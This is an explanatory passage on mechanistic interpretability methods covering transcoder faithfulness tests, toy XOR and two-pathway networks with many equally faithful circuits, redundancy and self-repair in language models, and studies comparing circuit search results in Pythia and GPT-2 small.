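Ameisen and colleagues say that even a transcoder with no error might use a different mechanism from the original model, so they treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them on that model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would if 9 were added to itself. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

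They also tested the graphs more systematically, by ablating every feature in turn on 20 prompts and comparing the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers. Ordinary transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so this test is not clear evidence that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful.

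Some of these interventions are weaker tests than they seem. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. With attention fixed, suppressing A is almost guaranteed to weaken B, because the researchers calculated that link from the weights, so only the effect on C tests the model. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting validation very coarse.

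Their method can miss steps that the transcoder skips. To change a cross-layer feature, they set the MLP outputs over a range of layers to values calculated from the transcoder, so the original MLPs in that range can't respond to the change. If the model computes the result in two steps within the range, the intervention overwrites the second step with the transcoder's version. Testing for a skipped step requires changing the earlier layer alone and letting the later layers respond.

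Researchers sometimes rely on matching outputs when they need a test of this kind. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders to look for circuits in Qwen models of four sizes, and in the smallest it finds no circuit for extracting information. The replacement for that model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time, which the paper describes as "ruling out decomposition quality" as the reason no circuit was found. But the transcoder for the hand-built network matched every output and still had no second-layer features. High agreement makes a generally poor transcoder less likely, but the original model may still have the circuit and the transcoder may have replaced it with a shortcut.

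## Boolean networks with many perfect circuits

A recovery score can rule out explanations that fail to reproduce a model's output, but it can't distinguish between those that succeed. To learn how many succeed, a researcher has to test every possible explanation, which is feasible only in very small networks.

### Counting the circuits that work

Méloux and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on tiny MLPs trained on Boolean functions, such as XOR, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes their work as the most systematic demonstration that explanations need not be unique. To explain a network, researchers usually either find a circuit and then work out what it computes, or propose an algorithm and then search the network for activations that behave like its steps. With the first approach, Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits with zero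 error and multiple interpretations of the same circuit. With the second, they found multiple algorithms that passed the test of swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

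- P = ReLU(x − y), which is 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0.
- Q = ReLU(y − x), which is 1 only when y is 1 and x is 0.
- R = ReLU(x + y), which counts the inputs that are 1.
- S = ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

The network answers "true" when P + Q + R − 2S is above 0.5.

| x, y | P | Q | R | S | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
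| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | True |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | False |

Four neurons form 16 possible circuits. If we set the neurons outside the circuit to zero, six of the 16 give the right answer on every input: {P, Q}, {R, S}, {P, Q, S}, {P, R, S}, {Q, R, S} and the whole network. The two smallest describe different algorithms. {P, Q} checks for x without y or y without x, while {R, S} checks that at least one input is 1 but not both.

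A single circuit can also have several interpretations. If 1 means "true", S computes "x and y". If 0 means "true", S computes "not both x and y", and the output combines it with R differently. Some researchers would count these interpretations as two wordings of one explanation, but the circuits {P, Q} and {R, S} differ in more than wording, since they share no neurons.

Choosing the smallest circuit helps less as the network grows. If the network had two copies of each neuron, eight different two-neuron circuits would have perfect scores, and with ten copies there would be 200.

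### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output Y is A OR B, so Y always equals X.

{A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce Y perfectly when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes both pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

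Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers will systematically miss such causes if they rely on asking what would have happened without a component. Removing only A or only B leaves Y unchanged, so a researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

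Setting single components to chosen values gives more information. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the model's, assuming X is 1 half the time. Setting a component that the circuit leaves out does not change the circuit's output.

| Circuit | No change | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
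| {A} | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary faithfulness score uses only the "no change" column. Over all five columns, {A, B} is the only circuit without errors. The same kind of test works on the invented XOR network. If we set P to 0 when the input is (1, 0), the circuit {P, Q} outputs "false", but the full network still outputs "true" because of R. Similar changes rule out the other small circuits, leaving only the whole network of four neurons. This result is still informative, since it means that the network computes XOR in two ways at once.

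*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the point in general terms. An explanation's error depends on the questions a researcher asks of it:

error of an explanation = average over the chosen questions of distance(model's answer, explanation's answer)

The questions can include interventions, such as "What is Y if A is set to 1?" A task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest error. As long as at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce but not increase the number of perfect candidates.

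It is hard to know which questions to add. Both pathways are visible in this example, but in a large network, two pathways may be redundant on some inputs and not on others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

### Breaking a tie in a trained XOR network

In a series of blog posts, researchers tried several kinds of intervention on a network trained to compute XOR. The network has only two hidden layers of two neurons each, so they could list all its circuits. Two of them, numbered 34 and 44, matched the network equally well, even on noisy inputs and on inputs well outside the normal range.

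*Poking and editing the circuits* changed the values of neurons and compared the effects on the circuits and on the full network. When neurons inside the circuit were given other normal values, circuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than circuit 44. Extreme values were less useful. Nearly every candidate passed when these were set inside the circuit, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at extreme inputs. Every candidate failed when they were set outside it, but this is weak evidence against the circuits because the network never produces such values in normal use.

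*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then runs four tests that exchange activations between two inputs. The first two test whether the circuit can restore the behaviour and whether changing the circuit destroys it. Several circuits had perfect scores on both. The other two test whether the rest of the network can restore the behaviour without the circuit and whether changing the rest of the network disrupts it. Circuit 34 did better than all the others only on these last two tests.

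The information that settled the tie therefore came from the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, as it did with A and B. But it settled only the choice of neurons. Several versions of circuit 34 use the same neurons with different connections, and they all scored the same on all four tests.

### Backup components in language models

Language models also contain parallel pathways. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that when the open language model Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time. Each pathway takes the answer from a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the reasoning so far.

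Self-repair is a different kind of redundancy, in which a component contributes little until a researcher removes another one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when important attention heads were ablated, other heads compensated by contributing more. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate in the same way.

A circuit that omits one of two always-active pathways is incomplete even for ordinary text, but omitting an idle backup makes it wrong only about what happens after an ablation.

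Redundancy also limits what researchers can conclude from patching a single component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the size of the component's effect has a single correct value. But a large effect doesn't show that the component is the only place where the mechanism is, because another pathway might be enough to produce the behavior without it.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

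These results raise the question of whether circuits that look different also work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a word. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D".

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. They used ACDC, the pruning algorithm, to find circuits for each band and for a mixture of all four. They repeated each search three times with newly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits.

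They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.39 for two circuits from the same band and 0.37 for two from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in every model. On this evidence alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

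Tests of what the circuits do pointed the other way:

- **Band-specific connections helped every band.** In the largest model, adding them to the connections shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others.
- **Repeated searches found equally good circuits.** In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three searches of a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another search's test data was between 99 and 102 per cent of its accuracy on its own.
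- **A common set of connections was enough.** In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the complete circuits.
- **The full model used interchangeable activations.** When the researchers moved an activation from one band's sentence into another's, the four larger models gave the answer from the first sentence at least 94 per cent of the time.

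The researchers attribute most of the differences between circuits to the search. In the two-pathway example, ACDC would remove whichever pathway it tried first, because removing it makes no difference, and would then have to keep the other. In a language model with many such choices, small differences between the test sentences can determine which connections remain.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words had an accuracy of 92 per cent on more common words, but circuits found on more common words had an accuracy of only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, most of the other results held, but this asymmetry did not.

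To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the negative result in Pythia more convincing, though the mechanisms in a pretrained model might be harder to separate than two that the researchers built in.

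A completeness test doesn't narrow the 75 circuits down to one either. Removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. In the two-pathway example, {A} would fail the test because B still produces the right output. The Pythia circuits all pass, probably because all the circuits for a model include some connections that the model needs. A circuit can therefore have a good faithfulness score and pass a completeness test even though many of its connections are replaceable.

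The researchers say their evidence directly supports two explanations, that the search is unstable and that several different sets of connections can perform the task. The results don't establish that Pythia has several independent mechanisms for copying. To find out whether it does, the researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits in a targeted way.

### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

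In August 2026, Mahale reached a less reassuring conclusion from circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software to write such documentation would agree.

The study varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of the replacement values, the metric, the threshold that determines the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the computation is spread.

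The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. Not all of these pairs need be contradictory, since two statements might both place the computation in early layers and differ only on how widely it is spread, but many were. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from a widely distributed computation in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that it comes from a few components in late layers. Even Mahale's loosest standard would require at least 80 per cent of the circuits to support the same statement before a provider could file it.

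Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Circuit size had a larger effect. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. This is probably the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located.

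The circuits had little in common, with a median overlap of 4 per cent on the same measure as in the Pythia study. Differences in size explain some of this too. The sample includes 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,067 with 10,000. One circuit of each size can't have an overlap above 0.1 per cent, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of all pairs.

With size held fixed, statements based on the discovered circuits still disagreed less often than those based on random circuits (27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent). Without that control, the random circuits appear more consistent, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

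### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale raises the Pythia result as the strongest objection to the study. If different circuits all do the same thing, disagreement about their connections might be harmless. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3 per cent, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

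kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, because the observed agreement was only slightly above the 59.7 per cent or so expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The Pythia study reports agreement of 78 to 93 per cent for the four larger models, without correcting for chance. Its circuits were also much more accurate on average, with between 88 and 96 per cent of answers right. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79 per cent of examples at the lower accuracy and 92 per cent at the higher, so the reported agreement is roughly what unrelated errors would produce. The two studies may therefore not conflict on this point, despite their very different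 figures, and calculating kappa for the Pythia circuits would help settle whether they do.

They differ in which circuits they compare. The Pythia researchers used one main search method and chose a threshold for each model by weighing the circuit's size against its faithfulness. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on the words it came from. Mahale included every setting that an analyst could defend, and some of the resulting circuits barely work. Their average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size, where guessing between two names would give about 50 per cent.

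The metrics contributed to this, because just over half of Mahale's circuits came from comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance falls when a circuit is removed. A circuit can score well on it without being able to perform the task alone. Mahale's results therefore show how much the conclusions depend on the settings, but not how much circuits with high faithfulness scores disagree. Poor circuits can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because kappa was below 0.05 at every size, including those with the highest accuracy.

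The models and tasks may also matter. The copying task was designed to need only one mechanism, whereas the indirect object task involves several groups of heads and their backups. Mahale has planned a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160m with the same indirect object task. If the disagreement is similar there, GPT-2 is probably not the cause, which would leave the task and the range of settings as the main candidates.

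For now, the Pythia study makes a good case that different connections are not enough to infer different mechanisms. It doesn't show that any reasonable choice of settings will produce an equivalent circuit, and Mahale's results are strong evidence against that.

### If an explanation doesn't have to be unique

A common reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely takes this pragmatic view. It argues that the right description of a network depends on what the description is for, but that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the candidates and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation is best. But people who believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

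The pragmatic reply works well for prediction on familiar inputs. In the two-pathway model, {A} predicts Y correctly for every X, and adding B to the explanation would not improve the predictions.

It works less well for control. If a researcher relied on {A} and set A to 0 to switch Y off, Y would still follow X through B. Someone trying to remove a harmful ability from a language model could make the same mistake. An explanation used for control has to predict the effects of interventions like this one, and testing those predictions also rules out some of the competing explanations.

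Perfect circuits can also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. {P, Q} and {R, S} agree on all four inputs to the XOR network. But if x and y are both 0.5, P and Q are both 0, so {P, Q} outputs "false", while R is 1 and S is 0, so {R, S} outputs "true". The full network also outputs "true", but the original four inputs gave no reason to trust {R, S} more.

If the circuit for a behaviour may not be unique, researchers can't say that the behaviour is located in a circuit merely because the circuit reproduces it. They also can't infer that two models, or one model on two kinds of text, work differently merely because a search returned different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends testing each circuit under the other conditions before concluding that they do.

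It also recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs. This removes a lot of noise, but it can hide a real alternative. If two searches of the two-pathway model return {A} and one returns {B}, the majority rule keeps only A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, which here means saying that either pathway is enough.
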